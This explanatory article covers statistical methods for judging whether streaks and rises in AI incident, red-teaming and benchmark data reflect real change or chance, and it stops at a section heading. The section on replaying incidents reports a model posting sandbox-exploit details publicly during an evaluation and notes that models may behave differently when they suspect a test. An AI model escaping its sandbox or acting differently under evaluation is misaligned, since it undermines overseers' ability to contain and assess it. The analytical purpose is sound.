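# Telling real trends from chance streaks in AI incident and red-teaming data

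## How often chance alone produces streaks

Companies, regulators and researchers keep several kinds of records of how AI systems fail. Incident databases collect reports of harm from systems in use. Red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points, produces counts of successful attacks. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, produce a score for each new model. People look in these records for signs of change, such as three failures in a row or a week with twice the usual number of successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse). These patterns sometimes reflect a real change, but they often occur by chance. Even a system with a constant failure rate has bad weeks and runs of failures more often than most people expect. Statisticians have long studied how to distinguish real changes from chance, mostly outside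 AI. In one of their longest arguments, over whether basketball players get a "hot hand", experts missed a crucial error for three decades.

### An agent tested repeatedly

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. If an agent attempts a task 50 times, and each attempt is marked as a success or a failure, each attempt is a trial. The failure rate, q, is the probability that a trial fails. Nobody observes q directly, and the share of failures among the 50 trials is only an estimate of it. The trials are independent if they all have the same probability of failure, regardless of earlier outcomes. A streak of length k is k consecutive trials with the same outcome.

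Identical attempts can produce different results. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from software projects, and changed nothing between runs. Each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent averaged 31.4% and ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. Setting the temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its next word) to zero did not remove the variation. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and these small differences grew into different ways of solving the problem.

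Suppose an agent has historically failed 10% of its trials, and this week it fails 9 out of 50, where five would be normal. The usual summary is a p-value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines this as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation were correct. Here the assumptions are independent trials and a failure rate of 10%, and the probability of nine or more failures is 5.8%. By convention, a result is "statistically significant" if its p-value is at or below 5%, so nine failures are just above the cutoff, while ten (2.5%) would be significant.

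The 5.8% was calculated by assuming that chance alone caused the bad week, so it can't be read as the probability that chance was the cause. A review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found this misreading even among people with advanced statistical training. A small p-value also doesn't show which assumption was wrong. The rate may have risen, the trials may not have been independent, or someone may have picked this week out of many because it looked bad.

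A confidence interval is usually more useful. It gives the range of failure rates reasonably compatible with the data. For 9 failures in 50, the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 31% by Wilson's method, a standard method for proportions. Over many uses, 95% of such intervals contain the true rate, provided the assumptions hold. The bad week is therefore compatible with either an unchanged failure rate or a tripled one.

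Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size when that effect exists. If the agent's failure rate had doubled to 20%, a batch of 50 would reach the alarm level of ten failures only 56% of the time, so the test would miss the doubling in nearly half of all weeks. When a test finds nothing, the reason may be that its power was low.

Independence is the most doubtful of these assumptions. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of how fast agents operate a computer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the same 50 desktop tasks five times and got full credit on 87% of attempts. It got full credit every time on 42 tasks and never on six, so those six tasks accounted for 30 of its 32 failures. An analyst who sorted the 250 results by task would find six blocks of five straight failures. If trials were independent and had the same average failure rate, fewer than one such log in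 a hundred would contain even one run of five failures. The blocks appear because some tasks were too hard for the agent, not because the agent changed between attempts. The arithmetic in the rest of this section applies only to independent trials.

### Shift, drift and dependence

After an agent fails three times in a row, someone on the team may conclude that "something is wrong". They could mean that there was a shift, which is a change in the underlying failure rate at some point, as when a provider swaps the model behind a service overnight. The test for a shift compares the failure rate before and after a date. That date should come from outside the data, such as from a release note. If it was instead chosen by searching the data, the test has to account for that search.

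The claim could instead be about drift, a gradual change in the rate. For example, the websites that the agent visits may add obstacles month by month. A before-and-after comparison will misdate a gradual change and may miss it, so a test for drift has to measure the slope across the whole series.

The claim could also be that the trials are dependent, meaning that the outcome of one changes the probability of failure in the next. For example, a failed run might leave a corrupted file in a shared folder, which the next run then opens. The order of the failures matters much more here than their number, so the analyst compares the observed order with random reorderings of the same outcomes.

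Chance, dependence between runs and a shift in the system can all produce clusters of failures, so a cluster alone can't show which one caused it. Ritzwoller and Romano (2021), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, point out the same ambiguity in basketball research, where "hot hand" sometimes means that hits cluster and sometimes that one hit causes the next. An experiment's design can rule out some explanations. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of an agent with a model 52 times each on one machine-learning task, with every run in its own container so that nothing carried over to the next. This largely rules out dependence, but they acknowledge that a shift is still possible because the software builds, load and routing behind a hosted model can change at any time.

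### The longest streak to expect

How long a streak does chance produce when nothing has shifted or drifted? Schilling (1994), in *Long Run Predictions*, gives a derivation that needs only multiplication. Apart from the very first trial, a streak of failures can begin only right after a success. In n trials there are about n(1 − q) successes, and so about that many places for a streak to begin. At a fraction q of those places at least one failure comes next, at a fraction q² at least two, and so on. The expected number of streaks of length k or more is therefore about

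n(1 − q)qᵏ

Setting this equal to one and solving for k gives the typical length of the longest streak of failures:

log(n(1 − q)) / log(1/q)

For 1,000 independent runs at a 10% failure rate, that is log(900)/log(10), or 2.95. Three failures in a row somewhere in the series is what an analyst should expect to see. (The formula gives a typical length and not an exact average, which here is closer to 2.7. *Type II success runs of Bernoulli trials separated by a gap* (2025) still quotes it as an approximation.)

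The expected number of streaks of three or more is 900 × 0.001 = 0.9. Such streaks are rare and scattered, so their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare events. The probability of seeing none is e raised to minus the expected number, and e^(−0.9) is 0.41, so the probability that the series contains three failures in a row is about 59%. *Solution to the coin tossing problem* (1998), in the mathematics magazine Plus, uses the same rule for runs of heads. Code published by Cook (2012) in *probability of long runs* also gives 59%.

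If each trial has a 10% chance of failing, the probability that the first three trials of a series named in advance all fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. That is nearly 600 times less likely than three failures in a row somewhere in a thousand trials. A team that finds such a streak by searching back through a thousand runs has therefore learned almost nothing, whereas the same streak is informative if the team said beforehand that it would watch the first three runs after an update.

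Schilling gives the example of a roulette wheel at Monte Carlo that landed on black 26 times in a row in August 1913. For 26 spins chosen beforehand, he puts the odds against all of them landing on the same colour at about 68 million to one. But he guesses that fair roulette wheels have been spun half a billion times in total, and for a series that long his formula predicts a longest run of 27.

The failure rate makes a large difference to what counts as a long streak. For 1,000 independent trials the same two formulas give:

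| Failure rate | Typical longest streak of failures | Chance of 3 or more in a row | Chance of 4 or more | Chance of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 | 11% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 3.0 | 59% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 4.2 | 99.8% | 72% | 23% |
| 30% | 5.4 | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 82% |

The number of trials matters much less. At a 10% failure rate, ten times as many runs add just one failure to the typical longest streak. Schilling also found that the spread around the prediction hardly depends on the number of trials and is narrow at low failure rates. In 1,000 runs at 10%, the longest streak is two, three or four in about 99% of cases. Five failures in a row would therefore be good reason to look into that agent, but would be routine for an agent that fails 30% of the time.

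Streaks of successes follow the same formula with success and failure swapped, and people misread them at least as easily. If the failure rate stays at 10%, the longest streak of successes in 1,000 runs is typically about 44. So 40 clean runs picked out of the log afterwards are no evidence of a repair, but 40 clean runs immediately after a patch are decent evidence, since at the old rate that happens only 1.5% of the time.

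### Searching many places

Searching across categories can produce false alarms, just as scrolling through a log over time can. Suppose a safety team sorts incidents into 24 categories and tests each one for a rise at the 5% level, in a month when no rate has changed. If the tests are independent, each has a 0.95 probability of not raising a false alarm, and the probability that none of the 24 does is 0.95²⁴, or 29%. The team therefore has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm. *Statistical challenges in the development and evaluation of marker-based clinical tests* gives a 19% chance for just four subgroups of patients.

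The Šidák correction runs this calculation backwards. To hold the overall chance of a false alarm at α across m independent tests, the analyst tests each at

1 − (1 − α)^(1/m)

which for 24 tests and an overall 5% comes to 0.21%. The price is power. With 50 trials per category and a normal failure rate of 10%, the alarm level moves from ten failures to thirteen, and the chance of catching a true doubling in any one category drops from 56% to 19%. That's a steep price, and a team that pays it every month will sleep through a good many real problems.

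Confirming on fresh data is often the better remedy. The team treats the first month's alarms as provisional and retests only those categories, at the ordinary 5% level, on the next month's data. A category with a constant rate triggers an alarm in both months with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, and the chance that any of the 24 does so is about 6%. This protects against false alarms nearly as well as the Šidák threshold, and it detects a true doubling 31% of the time instead of 19%. It requires waiting for a second month of data, because dividing the first month's data differently doesn't count as a new test.

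A deliberately silly study used both remedies. The statistician Peter Austin and his colleagues randomly split the health records of 10.7 million Ontario residents into two halves. In the first half, they searched through 223 diagnoses until they had two for each astrological sign that looked significantly more common among people born under it. They then tested those 24 associations in the second half. Two passed at the usual 5% level, one between Leo and an intestinal problem and one between Sagittarius and an arm problem. Chance alone should produce one or two such results in 24 tests. Cancer World (2017) reports that no association remained after Austin adjusted the threshold for the number of hypotheses.

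The search doesn't have to be the work of one person. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, from 2025, counts 28 separate studies that each tied depression to some variable in the same US health survey. Each could present itself as a single test, and none corrected for the other 27. Any public incident database with many readers is open to the same thing, and no individual reader can see how many others looked and found nothing. (Checking one series again every day is also a search, and needs a remedy of its own.)

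### The week after the worst week

Picking out an extreme result also makes the next result likely to look like a change, because it will usually be closer to the average. Suppose a red team makes 50 attempts a week against a system, with an underlying success rate that stays at 10%. The average week has five successful attacks, and the worst of twenty weeks has about nine, or 18%. The developer ships a patch in response to that week, and the following week the count is back to about five. This looks like a 44% drop, but it would have happened even if the patch did nothing. After a week with nine successful attacks, the next week has fewer 94% of the time with no change in the underlying rate.

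This is regression to the mean, which Francis Galton first described in the nineteenth century. The worst week was the worst largely because of bad luck, which doesn't carry over to the next week. *Regression toward the mean*, a paper on detecting the effect, notes that people tend to mistake it for a real drift, when it comes from selecting the starting values instead of drawing them at random.

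A medical example comes from Camden, New Jersey, where a program sent nurses and social workers to patients who used hospitals very heavily. The program became nationally known, and other cities copied it before anyone ran a large randomized trial. In *Health Care Hotspotting*, Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 800 such patients to the program or to ordinary care. Among patients in the program, the probability of a hospital admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before, but it fell just as much among patients in ordinary care. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the program's patients were back in hospital, against 61.7% of the others. The before-and-after comparison also depended on the baseline. Compared with the period 12 to 18 months before the program, the probability of admission was 29 points higher after enrolment.

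Finkelstein told MIT News that health interventions run into this "almost by construction", because people intervene when things are unusually bad. Developers patch for the same reason. The best protection is a comparison group, which the Camden trial used. Developers can create one by leaving a random share of the attempts running against the unpatched system. Where that isn't possible, they should compare the new count with the average of all twenty weeks. In the example above, the apparent 44% improvement then disappears.

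Unusually high scores also tend to fall when a test is repeated. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, the model Qwen scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in its first run and 0.10 in its third. Anyone who reported only the best run would have described a level of performance that users were unlikely to see again.

### The law of small numbers

Even people with statistical training expect small samples to resemble the population more closely than they do. In *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971, reprinted in 1982), Tversky and Kahneman asked psychologists at two professional meetings to suppose that an experiment on 20 subjects had given a significant result (z = 2.23), and to estimate the probability that a further 10 subjects, analysed separately, would give a significant result by a one-tailed test. The median answer was 85%. The right answer is a little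 under one half, because if the true effect is exactly as large as the first experiment suggested, the expected z for 10 subjects is about 1.58, which is below the 1.645 needed for significance. The paper's title refers to the mistake of applying the law of large numbers to small samples.

Someone who expects each short stretch of a log to match the overall rate will often see changes that aren't there. An agent with a 10% failure rate will fail three or more times in 20 trials 32% of the time, which looks alarming, and will pass ten trials in a row 35% of the time, which looks like a fix. In SaaS-Bench, Google's Gemini scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70 on three independent runs of the expense task. On a chart this looks like improvement, but the best of three independent runs comes last a third of the time. Chance also affects comparisons between agents. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared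 pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

Readers who have learned how often chance produces streaks are probably more at risk of the opposite error, dismissing a real change as noise. In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) paid participants for accurate judgments about coin flips. The participants overestimated how often short sequences would be balanced, as Tversky and Kahneman would have predicted, but they also underestimated how close to balanced large samples would be. People with this second bias trust large samples too little. An agent with a 10% failure rate will fail at least 7 times in 50 trials (14%) about 23% of the time, so that result is little evidence of a change. The same agent would fail at least 130 times in 1,000 trials, a slightly lower share, in little more than one in a thousand such series.

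Analysts also miss real changes when they dismiss weak results one at a time. A p-value above 5% means only that the data are not unusual for a constant rate, and a rate that has risen may fit them equally well or better. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies that each have a p-value of 0.10. None is significant alone, but combining them with R.A. Fisher's formula gives a p-value of 0.01. Similarly, five mildly bad weeks in a row can add up to fairly strong evidence that the failure rate has risen, even if an analyst might rightly decline to act on any one of them.

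## Reading a rise in reported AI incidents

The calculations so far used a known number of trials, as when an agent fails 9 times out of 50. Public records of AI incidents contain only the failures. Nobody knows how often people used the same systems without harm, or how many failures journalists never heard about, so a rising count can mean more harm, more use or more reporting.

Many claims about rising incidents go back to one source, the AI Incident Database, an open repository of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Anyone can submit news reports, and human editors review them and merge reports of the same event into one numbered incident. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the database's totals as 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects news automatically in many languages, has much higher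 counts, with a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026. A tracker from MIT uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by type and severity, so a rise that appears in both the tracker and the database is not independently confirmed.

### Defining the incident

The first step is to define what counts as one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that they differ most over harm that nearly happened. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, and the EU's AI Act has a narrower category of "serious incident" that covers deaths, serious damage to health and a few similar outcomes. If an analyst joins an older series to a newer one that uses a different definition, the change in definition will produce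 a shift unrelated to AI.

Sidhu and colleagues also list as unsettled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The choice can change a count greatly. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. When they estimated how many people or conversations each entry covered, the 2024 figure stayed at two, but the 2025 figure rose to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two of the 2025 entries accounted for nearly all of that increase. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot personas across several platforms.

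The same search in the OECD monitor gave 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, which is too small a difference to interpret.

Their remedy is to write down a monitoring question with four parts before counting anything: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts, and over what period. In the self-harm example, the question is how many conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm go wrong in a specified way each calendar year. This makes it obvious that a news database can't answer the question directly, since hardly any such conversations make the news.

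### Choosing the date

Every incident has at least three dates: when it happened, when someone first reported it, and when an editor entered it in the database. A claim about harm needs the date the incident happened, because counts by date of entry mostly measure the editors' work.

The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists them with their dates of occurrence, which fall as follows:

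| When the event happened | Entries | Of which from Kosovo |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2024 | 12 | 0 |
| 2025 | 41 | 6 |
| January to April 2026 | 35 | 1 |
| May 2026 | 28 | 8 |
| June 2026 | 13 | 0 |
| July 2026 | 15 | 0 |
| No date | 4 | 0 |

Of the 148 entries added to the database during the quarter, only 56 (38%) describe events that happened in those three months. One of the others describes a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021. A headline announcing 148 new AI incidents in the quarter would be misleading, because 148 is the number added to the database, not the number that occurred in that period.

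The dates of occurrence are rough. Of the 144 dated entries, 18 fall on the first day of a month, when about five would be expected by chance. Some of these dates are probably placeholders for events whose exact day nobody knew, and for two entries dated 1 January 2020, perhaps only the year was known. This imprecision makes daily counts unreliable but mostly doesn't affect monthly counts.

### Allowing for late entries

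Counting by date of occurrence creates a new problem because counts for recent periods are always incomplete. By the end of July, the editors had had up to three months to find events from May but only days to find those from late July. Atherton mentions several incidents from the end of July that missed the cutoff. Some of the table's fall from 28 to 15 would therefore have appeared even if incidents had stayed equally frequent.

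The database also keeps adding incidents to past years, as Our World in Data warns in *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), which republishes the yearly totals. The May-to-July batch alone contains 41 events from 2025 and only four from 2024. If the totals of 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025 go by date of occurrence, as this warning implies, the 2025 total was less complete, and the true rise in recorded incidents is larger than the two totals show.

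The standard correction divides the count so far by the share of events that normally reach the database within the time elapsed:

corrected count = recorded count / share normally recorded by now

Suppose 60% of incidents are usually reported within a month, and last month has 12 reports so far. The corrected count is 12/0.6, or 20. Dividing by 0.6 also widens the uncertainty. A Poisson count of 12 has a 95% interval of about 6 to 21, so the corrected interval is about 10 to 35, even if the 60% is exactly right.

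Reporting delays vary widely by type of incident. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an average delay of 170 days for incidents with autonomous vehicles. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) since 2021, the median delay was one day, and 97.7% of incidents appeared within four months. Even so, the paper's correction for delays multiplied the latest month's deepfake count by up to five, so one extra report could add as many as five incidents to the corrected count.

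A simpler method, which avoids the multiplication, is to keep dated copies of the database and compare counts taken the same length of time after each period ended. For example, an analyst can compare the May count as of the end of June with the June count as of the end of July. Both counts will be about equally incomplete, as long as the editors worked at the same speed.

### Finding a measure of exposure

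Exposure is the amount of use in which incidents could have occurred. For self-driving cars, the natural measure is miles driven, and California requires companies that test such cars on public roads to report their mileage. Few other AI systems have exposure data this good.

Abraham and colleagues had to improvise a denominator for deepfakes. They took the eight most popular open-source deepfake tools and added up their stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where programmers star projects they like, halving each star's weight every 24 months. From February to September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the series, but the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average because the number of stars had also grown. The researchers leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or the star count had just grown faster than the incident count. It's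 hard to see how anyone could decide this from stars, which measure what programmers like and are a poor guide to how many fakes criminals send.

When the measure is this indirect, the analyst should repeat the calculation with several other measures and report a trend only if it still appears. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred. They called the trends in cyberattacks and deepfake scams unclassifiable, partly because attackers don't announce their attempts and nobody reports the failed ones.

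### Recording changes in reporting effort

The 15 Kosovo entries come from one editor, Atherton, who began looking more closely at the local press after reports of AI-generated media around the country's election. He then worked backwards in time to collect incidents that media abroad had missed. This improved the database but made changes in the incident count over time harder to interpret. The previous batch had a similar regional cluster. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April 2026 describes concentrated searches of Balkan and other southeastern European news.

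The effort that goes into finding and reporting incidents also changes outside the database. Atherton told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). New laws that require companies to disclose incidents also raise the number reported, as do better detection tools.

Better detection can make a rise in reports misleading. Suppose researchers record 50,000 software vulnerabilities one year and 100,000 the next because new tools have made flaws much easier to find, and attackers exploit 1% of the recorded flaws in both years. Finding a flaw doesn't create it, so the doubling is poor evidence that software became twice as dangerous. The steady 1% isn't evidence that the danger stayed level either, because the number of exploited flaws rose from 500 to 1,000. That number is a better measure of harm, but it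 may also have risen because people put more effort into detecting exploitation.

The analyst needs a log of when editors started a special search, added a source or a language, or changed the rules for inclusion. The analyst can then run every test twice, once on all entries and once without those that came from special searches.

### Comparing two counts

With the data prepared, the simplest test compares two counts from periods of equal length. It treats each count as Poisson. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so a count that averages 100 has a standard deviation of √100, or 10. If two periods have the same rate and produce counts a and b, the difference between them has a variance of about a + b, and

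z = (b − a) / √(a + b)

A z beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. For the yearly totals of 233 and 362, the difference is 129 and the sum is 595, so

z = 129 / √595 = 5.3

Chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than once in a million comparisons. The ratio of the two counts is 1.55, with a 95% interval from 1.32 to 1.83.

When counts are smaller, the relative change must be much larger to be statistically significant. Suppose a team records 20 incidents in one month and 30 in the next. The z for this 50% rise is only 10/√50, or 1.4. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.85 to 2.6, so the rate may have fallen slightly or more than doubled. At 40 and 60 incidents, the same 50% rise is just significant, with a z of 2.0.

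The test can also show how much a change in effort matters. Between May and June 2026, the number of events in the Atherton batch fell from 28 to 13, which looks like a significant improvement (z = −2.3). Without the eight Kosovo events in May, the fall is from 20 to 13, and z is only −1.2. Similarly, the database added 109 entries from February to April and 148 from May to July. That increase is significant (z = 2.4), but the number of entries added depends heavily on what the editors chose to search.

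These calculations assume that the analyst chose the two periods before seeing the data. An analyst who picks out the worst month or the worst of many categories needs the corrections for searching described earlier, and one who repeats the test as each report arrives needs the live-monitoring methods described later.

### When counts vary too much for a Poisson model

The Poisson distribution assumes that incidents arrive independently, but they often don't. One election can produce a dozen fake videos, or one journalist's investigation can uncover ten old cases. Such counts are overdispersed, meaning that they vary more than counts of independent events at a constant rate would.

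If clusters arrive independently, the ratio of variance to mean is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. If the May-to-July batch consisted of 133 single entries and one cluster of 15, the ratio would be (133 + 15²)/148, or 2.4. One search that supplied a tenth of the entries would therefore more than double the variance.

To allow for overdispersion, the analyst multiplies the variance in the test by this ratio. If the variance of the yearly totals is four times the Poisson value, then

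z = 129 / √(4 × 595) = 2.6

The rise from 233 to 362 is still significant, but by a much smaller margin, and the interval for the ratio widens to 1.1–2.2. The rise would stop being significant only if the variance were more than 7.3 times the Poisson value. The z for the monthly comparison of 20 and 30 drops to 0.7.

The ratio of four is an assumption, because two totals aren't enough to estimate how much a series varies. An analyst with monthly counts can estimate the ratio by fitting a trend and dividing the variance around the trend by the mean. Twelve months of counts give only a crude estimate, so it's wise to try several values, as above, and see where the conclusion changes.

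For longer series, regression models do the same job. A Poisson regression assumes that the logarithm of the expected count changes in a straight line over time:

log(expected count) = a + b × time + log(exposure)

The last term turns the count into a rate per unit of use. An analyst who has no measure of use must leave this term out, and the model then describes only the count. The rate ratio, e^b, is the factor by which the rate changes for each unit of time.

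A negative binomial regression has the same equation but lets the underlying rate vary randomly from month to month. If the mean is μ, its variance is

μ + αμ²

where α measures the extra variation. With 30 incidents a month, roughly the pace of 2025, and an α of 0.1, the variance is 30 + 90, or 120, which is four times the Poisson value. With one incident every two months, the same α adds only 5%. For frequent incidents the choice between the two models can therefore decide the result, while for rare ones it hardly matters.

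Neither model accounts for changes in how hard editors search for incidents. A negative binomial model widens the intervals to allow for random clusters, but if editors search harder every year, it will still estimate the resulting upward trend in reports with high confidence.

### Using the gaps between rare events

Severe incidents may be so rare that most months have none, and a monthly chart of zeros and ones shows very little. The time between events is more useful. If incidents occur independently at a constant rate, the probability that a gap lasts longer than t is

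e^(−t / average gap)

Suppose an AI system has had a severe incident every 100 days on average, and then one happens 12 days after the last. If the rate hasn't changed, the probability of a gap of 12 days or less is 1 − e^(−0.12), or 11%, so this gap is weak evidence of a change. Several short gaps together are stronger evidence. Suppose the team names a date in advance, such as the launch of a new version, and three incidents follow within 60 days. At the old rate, the expected number is 0.6, and the probability of three or more is 2.3%.

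The same formula shows how long a quiet period must last before it is good evidence that a repair reduced the incident rate. If the rate hadn't changed, there would still be a 37% chance of going 100 days without an incident. That probability falls to 5% only after 300 days, three times the average gap.

When the amount of use varies, it is better to measure the gaps between incidents in units of use, such as miles, than in days. Abraham and colleagues counted 39 vehicle incidents over 23.4 million autonomous miles in California between December 2020 and November 2024, or one per 600,000 miles. At the period's average mileage, that rate produces an incident about every 37 days. In the busiest month, when the cars drove 1.05 million miles, it would produce one every 17 days. Safety would seem to have suddenly worsened if the gaps were measured in days, although the risk per mile was the same.

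### Autonomous vehicles: a trend that reverses with the date

Nearly all of these problems arise in Abraham and colleagues' study of autonomous vehicles. They analyzed 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, described in 565 media reports, over the 128 months from July 2014 to February 2025. No incidents occurred in 57% of those months, and no month had more than four. They corrected recent months for late reports and fitted Poisson and negative binomial regressions to the monthly counts.

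Incidents increased when counted by the date they occurred. The negative binomial model gives a rate ratio of 1.436 (95% interval 1.105 to 1.868). The unit of time is one standard deviation of the series, about 37 months, so this ratio corresponds to growth of 12% a year (3% to 22%). The reported coefficient of 0.362 and p-value of 0.007 are consistent with this ratio and its interval. The variance was only 1.2 times the mean, and the Poisson model fitted almost as well.

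The paper says the trend declined when measured by date of report, but it gives much less evidence for this half of the contrast. The passage that mentions the decline gives no figures. A later passage, in the part on deepfakes, gives a rate ratio of 0.357 for vehicles (p < 0.001), which is probably the report-date result, but it doesn't name the kind of date or the unit of time. The two analyses may also have counted different things, since the data processing description refers to monthly counts of reports, and the average incident generated seven or eight reports. If so, the reversal comes partly from counting articles instead of events, and a few heavily covered early crashes could explain it.

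The p-value for the trend in monthly incidents also looks wrong. A straight-line fit gives a slope of +0.006 a month with a p-value of 0.775, which would mean no detectable trend. But with 128 months and the reported variance of 0.75, a slope of that size has a standard error of about 0.002, so the p-value should be below 0.01. The paper attributes the mismatch to the two models' different units of time, but changing the units can't change a p-value. A p-value of 0.775 would fit a series with a variance of about 70. Elsewhere the paper reports a residual variance of about 65 from a forecasting model, compared with 0.75 in the incident-date analysis, so the p-value may come from an earlier version that counted reports. The rise by date of occurrence seems sound, and the claim of a reversal is plausible but needs the missing numbers.

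The study's other comparison is better documented and more worrying for anyone who relies on news. Companies testing autonomous vehicles in California must report every collision to the state within ten days. The monthly number of incidents in the AI Incident Database had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of reported collisions, and shifting one series by up to six months never produced a significant correlation. (The paper reports an overlap of 85 months, but the dates it gives span 74.) In October 2023, Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one dragged a pedestrian, and its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the average for vehicle incidents in the database rose over the following six months, which the researchers attribute to the news coverage.

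Even the significant rise by date of occurrence isn't evidence that the cars became more dangerous. The fitted trend implies about three and a half times as many incidents a month at the end of the period as at the start, but the researchers estimate that the amount of driving grew roughly a hundredfold over the same decade. For the four years with mileage data, they calculate that incidents per million miles fell. That decline isn't significant (p = 0.274), and the rate divides incidents from several places by miles driven only in California. They conclude that the counts rose because deployment grew, not because risk did. That is likely over the whole decade, though the four years of mileage data can't establish it.

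### More reports and less harm per use

The two-count test extends easily to unequal exposure. If people used AI r times as much in the second year as in the first, a constant rate of harm per use would put a share r/(1 + r) of all incidents in the second year. Suppose that use tripled between 2024 and 2025. The second year should then have 75% of the 595 incidents, or 446, with a standard deviation of √(595 × 0.75 × 0.25), or 10.6. It had 362, so

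z = (362 − 446) / 10.6 = −8

The same totals that showed a highly significant rise in reports now show a highly significant fall in reports per use. Reports grew by 55%, so reports per use fell if use grew by more than that. The calculation can't correct for changes in reporting, though. If journalists covered a smaller share of incidents in the second year, perhaps because deepfake scams had stopped being news, harm per use could have risen while reports per use fell.

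Several groups have tried to estimate how fast AI use has actually grown. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by a company that insures AI, combined four measures of incidents and five of use, each scaled to 1 in 2023. Incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about 4.5-fold a year, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by 80% in two years. When any one measure was left out, the fall was still between 69% and 89%.

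That agreement offers limited reassurance because there are only three yearly points and several of the measures have gaps in 2023. The incident measures also include lawsuits and banned accounts, and companies that invest more in detection will ban more accounts. At OpenAI, moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while user messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell by only about 12%. Use of AI has clearly grown faster than recorded incidents, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the measures used.

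Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users had about 4 million chatbot conversations relevant to their question about self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million and 4 million of them. Bad responses increased by a factor of 1.7 while conversations tripled, so the share that went wrong fell from 60% to 33%. After roughly allowing for error, they give a 59% probability that harm per conversation fell as the number of conversations grew, 10% that both rose, and 32% that the trend is too unclear to classify.

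The two estimates aren't independent, which weakens the result. The researchers calculated the number of bad responses by multiplying the number of conversations by failure rates that OpenAI had published for its own models, and they applied those rates to every other company's chatbots too. The evidence of improvement therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's tests of itself. Even if the improvement is real, 1.6 million more conversations went wrong in 2025 than in 2024. A crisis line planning its staff needs the total number of such conversations, rather than the rate a regulator needs to decide whether a product has become safer.

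### Replaying an incident

Some incidents are too rare for any of these tests. If an AI agent does something alarming once, there is no earlier count to compare it with, and waiting for more cases would be a poor plan. If someone can run the system again, they can recreate the situation repeatedly and see how often the same thing happens.

Atherton's roundup lists a suitable case from April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview reportedly posted details of a sandbox exploit (a way around the limits of a closed test environment) to public websites during an evaluation by its developer, Anthropic. A single event can't show whether the model would do this in half of all runs or one in a thousand. The team could estimate the rate by running the same scenario repeatedly, and could also change one detail at a time, such as the instructions or the model version, to see whether the rate changes.

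A team can replay an incident many times to estimate how often the same scenario leads to failure. The team restores the starting conditions in a sealed copy of the environment, writes down what will count as a failure, and then runs the scenario repeatedly, with nothing carried over between runs. If 6 of 20 replays fail, the estimated failure rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from 15% to 52% by Wilson's method. With 30 failures in 100 replays, the interval narrows to between 22% and 40%. The team must exclude the original incident from the count because it chose the scenario on the basis of that failure.

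The result applies to that scenario, not to ordinary use. To estimate how often the failure would occur in practice, the team also needs to know how often the scenario arises, which is usually harder to find out than the failure rate. If the scenario arises once in 10,000 runs and the model fails in 30% of replays, the expected rate is three failures per 100,000 runs. A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test, so a low failure rate in replays might not hold in practice.

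## Making attack success rates comparable over time

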